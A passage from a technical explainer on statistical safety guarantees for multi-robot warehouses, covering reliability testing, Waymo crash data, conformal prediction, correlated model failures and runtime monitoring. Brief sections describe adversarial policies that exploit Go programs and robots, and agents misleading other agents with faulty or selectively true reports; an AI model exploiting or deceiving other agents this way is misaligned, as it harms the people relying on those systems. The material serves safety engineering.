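The second claim would still permit 18 violations a year. The robots make 18.25 million crossings in a year, so if p is the chance of a violation on each crossing, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − (1 − p)^18,250,000. The limit in the last row is the value of p that makes this chance 1 per cent, which is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

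Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of a violation is below 1 per cent takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298 years without a violation, however busy the warehouse is. A busier warehouse collects crossings faster, but each crossing must also be safer to keep the yearly chance at 1 per cent. At the same confidence, one year without a violation shows only that the yearly chance is below 95 per cent, and ten years show that it is below 26 per cent.

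If one violation occurs during the trial, the engineers need about 4.7/p crossings instead of 3/p, so the test for a rate of one in a million takes 95 days. In practice they would retrain the camera network after a violation. The retrained network has its own error rate, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero.

The formula also assumes that the crossings are independent. If dust on a lens causes false "empty" reports for an hour, that hour's crossings at the junction provide little more evidence than a single trial. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, a research project whose listed applications include warehouses, lists dependent data as one of the main difficulties with learning agents.

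The engineers could test the camera network on stored photographs of occupied junctions to save time, but they would need 5.4 billion of them for the last row. A person labelling one photograph a second without a break would take 172 years and, at one mistake in 10,000, would get more than half a million labels wrong. A simulator could produce the images and correct labels much faster, but the resulting limit would apply only to simulated images.

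### What earlier evidence can add

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to software with no learned parts. They argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates people expect of life-critical software. To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the formula above requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write their own versions of the same program and the engineers multiply the versions' failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can confirm that by experiment for failures this rare.

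Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), considered what a clean record predicts. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that a system with a clean record of length t₀ stays clean for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After one clean year, the warehouse would have an even chance of a second. For a 99 per cent chance that the next year is clean, the owner would need 99 clean years. This is fewer than 298 because the calculation averages over all the failure rates that remain possible, whereas the earlier one rules out high rates with 95 per cent confidence.

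Owners usually know something before the test begins. Conservative Bayesian methods use this knowledge without requiring a complete prior distribution, which nobody could justify in detail. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), start from a probability θ that the system has no fault at all that could cause a failure. For the remaining 1 − θ, the engineer assumes whichever failure rate p gives the worst prediction. After n clean crossings, the chance that the next m are clean is then at least

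the minimum over p of [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

A frequent fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a very rare one probably won't cause one in the next year, so the worst p lies in between. With θ = 0.9, the chance of a failure-free next year at the worst p reaches 99 per cent after about 3.4 years without failure.

That is much shorter than 99 years, but it depends on the 0.9. The number is believable for the design of the floor-plate interlock, a small conventional device that engineers can review and prove correct, but not for the camera network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that the safety literature treats some conventional software as "possibly perfect", but that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to treat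 those models the same way. With θ = 0, the formula has no useful minimum, and the owner has to go back to counting crossings.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Road traffic offers far more data than a warehouse. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

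Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The latest peer-reviewed comparison it lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million of those miles. Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas and on the same types of road. They divided the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

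Waymo applies the same methods to the longer record on its website. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences given there.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent |

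The injury baseline includes an upward correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, drivers do not report to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. An earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, so the result has changed little while the distance grew 38-fold.

Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Drivers no better than average would therefore have a 5.2 per cent chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence. Some less severe outcomes are also too rare to judge. Waymo counts 9 head-on collisions in which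 an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, and the difference is not significant.

These miles come from many software releases. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and it assesses each new release by other methods before deployment. The pooled figures are good evidence about the service so far, but weaker evidence about how the next release will perform. The warehouse has the same problem each time its engineers retrain the camera network.

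The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that the police would have recorded only 22 per cent of them if a human had been driving. Of the crashes in that 22 per cent, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The city results ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the IIHS considered the sample too small to be reliable. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because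 only Waymo had disclosed its mileage.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the baseline, average human traffic, includes old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury insurance claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. The study covered 25 million miles and addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers.

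Waymo's record shows that a large fleet can measure injury rates well, which should give the warehouse owner some encouragement. But those injuries occur about 0.67 times per million miles, whereas the owner wants to rule out an event with a probability of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per crossing and can collect data from only one warehouse.

### Conformal prediction

Crash statistics summarise what a fleet has done. A robot planning its next few metres needs something else, namely how far another robot might end up from the position that a neural network predicts for it. Conformal prediction provides such a margin for any predictor, however poor. In its split form, the engineers proceed as follows:

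1. They train the predictor on one part of their data and set the other part, n recorded cases, aside for calibration.
2. For each calibration case they compute a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. They sort the scores and choose as the threshold C the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, rounded up to a whole number.
4. They claim that the next prediction will be off by at most C, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

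With n = 99 and a permitted error rate of δ = 0.05, k is 95, so C is the 95th smallest score. The claim holds because the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it cannot exceed C. The argument does not depend on the network's structure or the shape of the distribution, so a bad predictor makes C larger but does not invalidate the guarantee.

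The 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and they draw only one. If the 99 cases happen to be easy, C will be too small, and future predictions will exceed it more often than one time in twenty. The share of future cases that C covers has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across calibration sets, and it is below 90 per cent for about one set in 40.

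The difference matters more for rare errors. If δ is one in a million and there are fewer than 999,999 cases, k exceeds n and the rule gives an infinite threshold, which is correct but useless. With exactly 999,999 cases, C is the largest score, and the probability that the true error rate is still above one in a million is (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, or 37 per cent. To reduce this probability to 5 per cent, the engineers need the same 3.0 million cases as before, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Conformal prediction seems to need only a third of the data because it makes a weaker claim.

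### Planning a path around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses such thresholds to steer a robot among people. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at each of the next steps, and calibration gives a radius C for each prediction. The planner then looks for the best path that stays at least the safety distance plus C away from every predicted position. The robot carries out the first command, observes the pedestrians again and replans.

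The guarantee covers a whole mission of T steps, so Lindemann and colleagues allowed each step a failure probability of δ/T. The chance that any prediction fails during the mission is then at most δ, even if the failures are related. This requires larger margins. With δ = 0.05, T = 20 and 2,000 calibration cases, the prediction for each step may fail with probability at most 1 in 400, and C is the 1,996th smallest score.

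They proved that the robot violates the safety distance in at most a fraction δ of missions if three conditions hold. The planner must find a permitted path at every step, the pedestrians must behave as they did in the calibration data, and the pedestrians must not change their behavior in response to the robot. The third condition is doubtful in the warehouse, because robots that share junctions constantly react to each other. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) is part of current work on settings where others do react to the robot.

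In the first simulation, a robot moved among three pedestrians. All predictions stayed within their margins in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6 per cent, although the guarantee was only 95 per cent. Dividing δ among the steps had made the margins larger than necessary. Replanning at every step reduced the average cost, which penalised speed and distance, to 367, compared with 414 for a robot that kept to its first plan.

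In the second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. That is just enough to support a violation rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, since the upper limit is 4.7 per cent. However, the theorem does not strictly cover these runs, because they tested a slightly different system. Each run lasted 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues had only enough data to calibrate the margins for 30. They also used the smallest margin found for each prediction distance, and allowed the planner to relax the safety condition when it found no permitted path.

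Five per cent is also a very high failure rate for R1, since it would allow 2,500 violations a day if applied to every crossing. A limit of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 20 steps would require at least 36 billion calibration cases. In the warehouse, margins of this kind would be more useful for choosing efficient paths, with the interlock still in place at the junctions.

Other planners combine the margins with methods from the earlier sections. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a version of conformal prediction for time series to build shields during operation around the regions where other agents are likely to be. These shields protect the robot only while the prediction errors stay within the margins, so their guarantee is soft. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planning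 frameworks for moving surroundings.

### From one component to the whole system

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that existing methods can provide any provable guarantee for safety-critical systems with learned components. They have three main reasons:

- Formal verification covers small changes to given inputs and, in their account, networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use have millions.
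- Testers often measure how many of a network's neurons their tests activate, as they would count the lines of a program that their tests execute. A neuron has no clear meaning of its own, and this measure correlates only weakly with the number of faults found.
- Both take place before deployment, when nobody knows all the conditions the system will meet.

The 2026 contest results have made the size limit in the first point out of date, but defining "occupied" is still a problem. The third point is the hardest to answer, and it also applies to statistical tests.

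Their alternative is a statistical guarantee in the form introduced in the first section, "error at most e with confidence 1 − d". The error of a network N is

the sum of O(x) over all inputs x for which N(x) is wrong,

where O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. An error on a common scene therefore counts for more than an error on a rare one. Part of the error may be impossible to remove. If a robot's bumper is just over the line and two people disagree about whether the junction is occupied, no network can agree with both.

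In the first of the method's two steps, engineers analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation. They write the requirement in temporal logic, built from statements such as "the camera network detects the robot", and attach an error rate and a confidence to each statement. They then work out what these numbers imply for the requirement. In the second step, they examine the learned component by itself to establish its error rate and confidence.

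For the second step, Bensalem and colleagues place a runtime monitor next to the network. A neural network turns each image into a list of internal values before it gives an answer. The monitor's designers sort recorded scenes into groups with similar values and draw a box around each group. A box is positive if the network was right about its scenes and negative if wrong. In operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new scene falls into a positive box and rejects it if the box is negative. The designers can then use statistical methods to bound the error rate inside each box and estimate how often new scenes will fall into any of the boxes.

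Bensalem and colleagues left the combination of the two claims to future work, and they report no experiment with the complete method. A crude combination is possible, but it needs many test scenes. Suppose there are 1,000 positive boxes, and the engineers want an error rate of at most one in a thousand in every box, with 95 per cent confidence for all boxes together. They can divide the 5 per cent equally among the boxes, which leaves d = 0.00005 for each. By the formula for clean trials, each box then needs about 9,900 scenes without an error, or 9.9 million in total. If they tested the network and its monitor as one unit, 2,995 accepted scenes without an error would support the same limit on the average error rate. With the larger test, however, the engineers also learn which boxes are weak, so the monitor can reject the answers there.

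The scenes in this count must also be new. If engineers draw a box around scenes the network got right, and then count the same scenes as evidence for the box, they will always find zero errors. If some new scenes produce errors, the engineers need a different bound. Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/d)/(2e²) scenes to keep the difference between the observed and true error rates below e with confidence 1 − d. For e = 0.001 and d = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million scenes for a single box.

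Each step has its own assumptions. The first needs a simulator that resembles the real surroundings, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily realistic. The second needs scenes drawn from operating conditions, which do not exist yet for a new warehouse. To connect the steps, the engineers also have to decide whether the camera network's errors are related to failures elsewhere in the system. If they are unrelated, one average error rate is enough. If they are related, for example because a power dip can dim the lamps and delay radio messages at the same moment, the average is misleading, and the engineers need a separate error estimate for each scene as it occurs.

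## What happens to soft guarantees when many agents act together?

Most statistical evidence concerns one robot or one network, but the warehouse owner needs a figure for fifty robots. To get it, the engineers must know how often failures coincide and whether the failure rates they measured will stay the same once the robots react to one another.

### From one robot to fifty

Suppose each of ten robots gets through a day without causing a violation with probability 0.99. Write Fᵢ for the event that robot i causes one. The chance that at least one robot does so is at most the sum of the separate chances:

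Pr(F₁ or F₂ or … or F₁₀) ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.10.

If each of ten robots is safe with probability 0.99, all ten are safe with probability at least 0.90, no matter how their failures are related. The probability is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 if the failures are independent and 0.99 if the robots always fail together.

| Number of robots | No two fail on the same day | Failures are independent | All fail on the same days |
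|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.99 |

Assuming that the robots fail independently gains very little when failures are rare, so the engineers may as well leave the assumption out. For a 99 per cent chance that all fifty robots are safe, each robot's failure probability can be at most 0.000200 without the assumption and 0.000201 with it.

A bound for the whole fleet has to add up the probabilities of the right events. R1 concerns pairs of robots, and fifty robots form 1,225 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding on a given day, the chance of at least one collision in the fleet that day is at most about 12 per cent.

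The expected number of failures is the same in all three columns, even though the last looks best. If ten robots always fail together, then on average they all work on 99 days out of 100 and none works on the other day. Whether that is better than ten separate failures depends on whether the warehouse can cope with losing one robot at a time.

### A backup for the camera

With a backup sensor, a violation requires both sensors to fail at once, and it matters far more whether their failures are dependent. Suppose the camera network misses a robot in one of every million crossings, and a laser scanner misses a robot in one of every thousand. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss in one of every billion crossings. At 18.25 million crossings a year, that happens about once every 55 years.

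Now suppose that a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the scanner, such as thick dust. With p and q for the two miss rates and c for the share with a common cause,

Pr(both miss) = p × (c + (1 − c)q) = 10⁻⁶ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷.

This is a hundred times worse, or nearly two double misses a year. Buying a better scanner would not help, because even with q = 0 the result stays at 10⁻⁷. If the engineers know nothing about c, they can guarantee only 10⁻⁶, the camera's miss rate on its own.

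Measuring c is impractical. To keep double misses below 2 × 10⁻⁹, c must be no more than about one in a thousand. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers would need 2,995 camera misses, all of which the scanner caught. The warehouse would take 164 years to produce that many. Engineers instead have to use the design to argue that the sensors fail independently, for example by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles and have separate power supplies. The floor plates proposed earlier are a good choice in this respect, since dust and darkness don't change a robot's weight.

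### How often failures coincide

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. On a million test inputs, most versions failed rarely and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

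The programmers did not have to copy from each other for this to happen. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained it by the difficulty of the inputs. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written independently then both fail on a random input with probability

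E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that two agents both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures. Suppose one scene in a hundred is so dark that each camera network independently misreads it with probability 0.1, and no network misreads any other scene. Each network then has an error rate of one in a thousand. Two networks both fail on one scene in 10,000, but multiplying their error rates would give one in a million.

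Language models provide newer evidence, because researchers can put the same questions to many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Nobody has publicly stated a direct relationship between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. This would follow from the formula if better models mostly fail on the questions that are hard for all of them.

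Two models can agree on most of their shared errors even if they rarely err together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which divides the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, have six of these in common, and give the same wrong answer to five. They agree on 83 per cent of their shared errors, but the stricter measure gives 5/14, or 36 per cent. If one model checks the other and raises an alarm whenever they disagree, the relevant figure is the share of the first model's errors that the check misses, which is five of ten, or 50 per cent.

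Voting among models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. Including some weaker models also lowered the result, though a vote can tolerate quite a few of them if errors are independent. Here, the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

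*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found a mean correlation of 0.771 between pairs of models. If k forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them has the effect of averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent forecasts. For these three models, that is about 1.2. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone produces an error in every forecast. The comparison with humans would be stronger if both groups had answered the same questions.

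A warehouse in which all fifty robots run the same route policy has even less diversity. Every copy of the network has the same flaws, so the fifty robots amount to a single agent as far as design faults are concerned.

A common cause disrupted a real fleet on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in some places blocked the street, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

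Suppose 1,000 cars each need help one per cent of the time, independently of one another. About ten need help at any moment, and a staff of twenty will almost always be enough. If a power cut raises the proportion needing help to 30 per cent, 300 cars need it at once. Each car's average over the year would hardly change, so a guarantee based on that average would not reveal the shortage of staff.

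### When the other agents react

A robot's failure rate also depends on what the robots around it do. Suppose engineers use conformal prediction to set a safety margin from past prediction errors, then give the robot a bolder route policy. The other robots now brake earlier or choose different aisles. The past data doesn't include this behaviour, so the old errors no longer indicate how large the new ones will be. If the engineers recalibrate and change the margin, the robot drives differently again, and so do the others. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* rates situations unlike the training data as more likely and more severe when several learning agents interact.

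*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* breaks this circle by changing the policy in limited steps. In each round, the robot drives with its current margin r, and the engineers find the margin q that would have covered enough of the observed errors. Before they change the policy, they add an allowance for the others' reactions. Let κ be the most by which a prediction error can grow, in metres, for each metre by which the margin changes. The new margin r′ must then satisfy

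r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If the robot has been too cautious, so that q ≤ r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With a current margin r of 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.5, the new margin is 1.33 metres. Going straight to 1 metre would be unsafe because the others might react to the change. If q is still 1 metre after the next round, the margin falls to 1.11 metres. A robot whose margin is too small needs to raise it above q. With r = 2 metres and q = 2.5 metres, the new margin is 3 metres.

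The paper proves that, with confidence 1 − δ over the current round's data, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided the planner finds a permitted path. The guarantee also requires a first margin known to be safe and a valid limit on how strongly other agents react.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the predicted region in 90 per cent of runs. The method reached this target in every round while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres. When the simulated engineers recalibrated without the allowance, the share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. A second test, with a quadcopter flying among five others, had no such collapse, and none of the rules led to collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions with everyone, so they reacted only slightly to changes in the policy. The proof that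 the margin settles requires κ to be below one third, but in the quadcopter test the margin settled at about 1 metre even with κ at 0.6.

The limit on reactions is hard to justify at a junction, where robot 1 goes first if it arrives slightly before robot 2 and waits if it arrives slightly after. A tiny change in robot 1's speed can therefore change robot 2's position by several metres. The method requires reactions that grow in proportion to the change, but right-of-way rules produce jumps. The method is better suited to open floors, where robots gradually make room for each other.

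Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate in rounds, but they treat each round as a mapping from all agents' old behaviour to their new behaviour. They prove that the rounds converge if this mapping always brings two different behaviours closer together. If a one-metre change in the margin leads to a 0.8-metre change in the next round, the changes shrink towards zero. If it leads to a 1.2-metre change, they could keep growing, because each robot keeps more distance when the other becomes less predictable, and so becomes less predictable itself. The safety guarantee applies to the stable behaviour at the end, so the owner still needs protection during the earlier rounds. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6 per cent higher than with other conformal methods.

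### Counting missions instead of robots

Teams of robots also complicate calibration because their errors during one mission are related. Dust in a hall, for example, can affect all fifty robots working there, so they do not provide fifty independent measurements. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore reduce each mission to one number for each class of robot. If at least four of five robots must stay within their margin, they take each robot's largest error and use the fourth smallest of these five values. The sample size is then the number of missions, and the robots within a mission may depend on each other in any way.

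After each batch of missions, the robots compute new margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, allowing for reactions like the one above. Cherenson and Panagou prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the next mission meets the requirement for a given class with probability at least 1 − α. They assume that missions are independent of each other and that the engineers know how strongly the margins affect the errors. If no suitable new margin exists, the robots use an initial margin that must already be safe.

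One test of the method used six simulated drones carrying a load together, three light and three heavy. The margin covered the difference between the force a drone was meant to apply and the force it did apply. The target was for the margins to hold in 90 per cent of missions. After five rounds of 500 missions, they held in 99.93 per cent for the light drones and 96.11 per cent for the heavy ones. The drones' largest position errors were 27 per cent smaller on average than without margins, although their typical errors were slightly larger.

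A guarantee for a team can be much weaker for each member. If a team of five robots meets its requirement when at most one robot exceeds its margin, and it does so in 90 per cent of missions, then a robot picked at random is only guaranteed to stay within its margin with a probability of at least 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

For the warehouse, the engineers have to decide what counts as a mission. If dust or lighting affects all robots for a day at a time, a day is a reasonable choice, even though it contains 50,000 crossings. Under the rule used by Cherenson and Panagou, they then need at least 29 days of data for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 299 days for α = 0.01. They have to collect a new batch each time they update the margins.

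### Opponents that search for a weakness

The agents discussed so far react to a robot without trying to make it fail, but an opponent that benefits from failures can search for behaviour that causes them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis, Wild and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, where a runner has to get past a blocker, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. The attacking policy stopped it in 86 per cent, after training for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner. It fell down and moved its limbs in a way that made the runner stumble, usually without touching it, instead of learning to block.

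When the runner could no longer see its opponent's position, it won nearly every game against the attacker but did worse against ordinary blockers. Retraining the runner against the attacker also helped, until Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the improved runner.

A runner that loses to an ordinary blocker about half the time may simply be a weak player, but strong players can be exploited too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo responds to the danger too late. Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned this method and,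 using it without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program.

Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained a new attacker against each:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions that contain the trick | 91 per cent |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81 per cent |
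| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78 per cent |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood the new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, since the rules are exact, the board is small and the program can practise against itself without limit.

For a guarantee, the difference is between an average and a maximum. Let π be the agent's policy and b the behaviour of the others. A test shows that

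E[fail(π, b)] ≤ e, for b drawn from some distribution D,

while an opponent chooses the b that makes fail(π, b) as large as possible. If a tactic has a probability of one in a million under D, the policy can lose to it every time and the average rises by only one in a million. More tests from D will not reveal the problem. The statistical methods described so far are no help here, because an opponent that studies the policy does not draw its behaviour from D.

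A single owner has no reason to set its robots against each other. But if two companies share a loading yard, one company's policy may learn that the other's robots brake whenever something edges towards them, and take the right of way every time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training for fast delivery rewards any behaviour that shortens delivery times. The other company's mean delivery time (R3) would get worse. A shield that accounts for every action in its model would still enforce R1, because its proof does not depend on how likely each action is.

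### Three layers with a probability for each

Engineers who cannot prove every part of a system could attach a probability to each part and combine the results. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for agents in which a language model makes the plans. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Its plan passes through three layers:

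- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions, the rules of the home and ethical limits before the robot looks at its surroundings.
- The operational layer uses the sensors to check that current conditions lie within the operational domain, the set of conditions for which the guarantee holds. It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer monitors the movement itself and corrects commands with control barrier functions, for example to limit the force of the arm.

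The layers form a chain of promises like the one between the cars in a platoon, except that each promise now holds only with some probability. Write U, O and F for the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their promises. From the separate probabilities alone, it follows that

Pr(U and O and F) ≥ Pr(U) + Pr(O) + Pr(F) − 2.

This is the same bound as for the ten robots. If the engineers also know how well each layer works on the cases that the earlier layers handled correctly, they can calculate the exact value:

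Pr(U and O and F) = Pr(U) × Pr(O given U) × Pr(F given U and O).

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the formulas with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers:

| What the engineers know | Result | What the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's own probability | 0.770 | A lower bound |
| Also that each pair of layers fails together in 2 per cent of cases | 0.830 | An upper bound, which the paper calls a lower one |
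| Also that all three fail together in 0.4 per cent | 0.826 | Exact |
| Probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 for the later layers, given success before them | 0.857 | Exact |

The formula behind the 0.830 counts a case as safe when all three layers fail, so the true value cannot be higher than 0.830. Adding only two of the three overlaps to the first bound gives a correct lower bound of 0.81. The two exact results should also agree, but they differ because a probability of 0.94 for the operational layer implies that this layer and the user layer fail together in 4.3 per cent of cases, not 2. The figures are only illustrations, but a certificate with such errors would overstate the robot's safety.

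Each layer checks something different, so all three have to work. Their failure rates of 5, 10 and 8 per cent therefore add up, which gives a far worse result than if the layers were backups for each other and the rates multiplied. A strong layer also cannot make up for a weak one. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the lower bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

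Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs at least three independently certified stages. A plan is available before the sensor data, and the sensor data before the movement, so no check made at one moment can cover all three. This is a convincing argument for checking at different times, but they accept that a single component could run all three checks in turn. They object that nobody could then audit the checks separately. Their case for three visible layers therefore rests mainly on auditing, which is a good reason to have them but doesn't show that they are necessary.

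The paper reports no experiments, and the probabilities it needs are hard to measure. Each step of a language model depends on the steps before it, so the usual formulas for independent samples do not apply. As with a retrained camera network, the developers must measure everything again if they replace the model. If one model serves several layers, the layers may also fail together. The first bound still holds in that case, but it can be too pessimistic to be useful.

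The architecture covers only one agent. Even if somebody measured a safety probability of 0.857 for each robot, the lower bound on the probability that the whole team is safe would reach zero with seven robots, because seven failure rates of 14.3 per cent add up to just over 100 per cent. If failures were independent, ten robots would all be safe with a probability of only 21 per cent.

Messages between agents create dangers that none of the three layers checks for. The user layer verifies that a request comes from an authorised person, but it does not examine what other agents report. One agent can mislead another with faulty instructions, or with a selection of true facts that suggests a false conclusion. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces every instruction back to a verified human, and call the extension to several agents the most urgent addition once the problems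 with a single agent are solved. Tracing would stop a robot from obeying an impostor, but it would help less when a robot with a dirty camera reports an occupied junction as empty, because that message does come from the sender it names.

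## What can monitoring promise while the system runs?

Engineers collect proofs and test results before the robots start work. In runtime verification, a program called a runtime monitor checks the current run against either a specification or the assumptions of a guarantee. The monitor reads only events such as "robot 1 enters the junction", so it also works for learned components that nobody can verify.

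*Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy* notes that monitoring scales better than model checking as the number of robots grows, because it checks only the runs that occur.

### Violated, satisfied or undecided

To build a monitor, a tool translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that may change state with each event it reads. Every state has a verdict. If α is the part of the run observed so far, the verdict on a property P is

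violated, if αβ ∉ P for every continuation β;

satisfied, if αβ ∈ P for every continuation β;

undecided, otherwise.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) traces these verdicts to work by Bauer and others, and uses them to re-prove Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every property combines a safety part with a liveness part.

The automaton for R1, which forbids two robots in one junction, needs three states for any number of robots: nobody inside, one robot inside, and violated. It moves to the next state when a robot enters and back one when a robot leaves, but it never leaves "violated". For R4, which requires a reservation before entry, a small automaton for each robot records whether the robot holds an unused reservation. The table shows both monitors running on the five-step collision from the first section, with two steps added.

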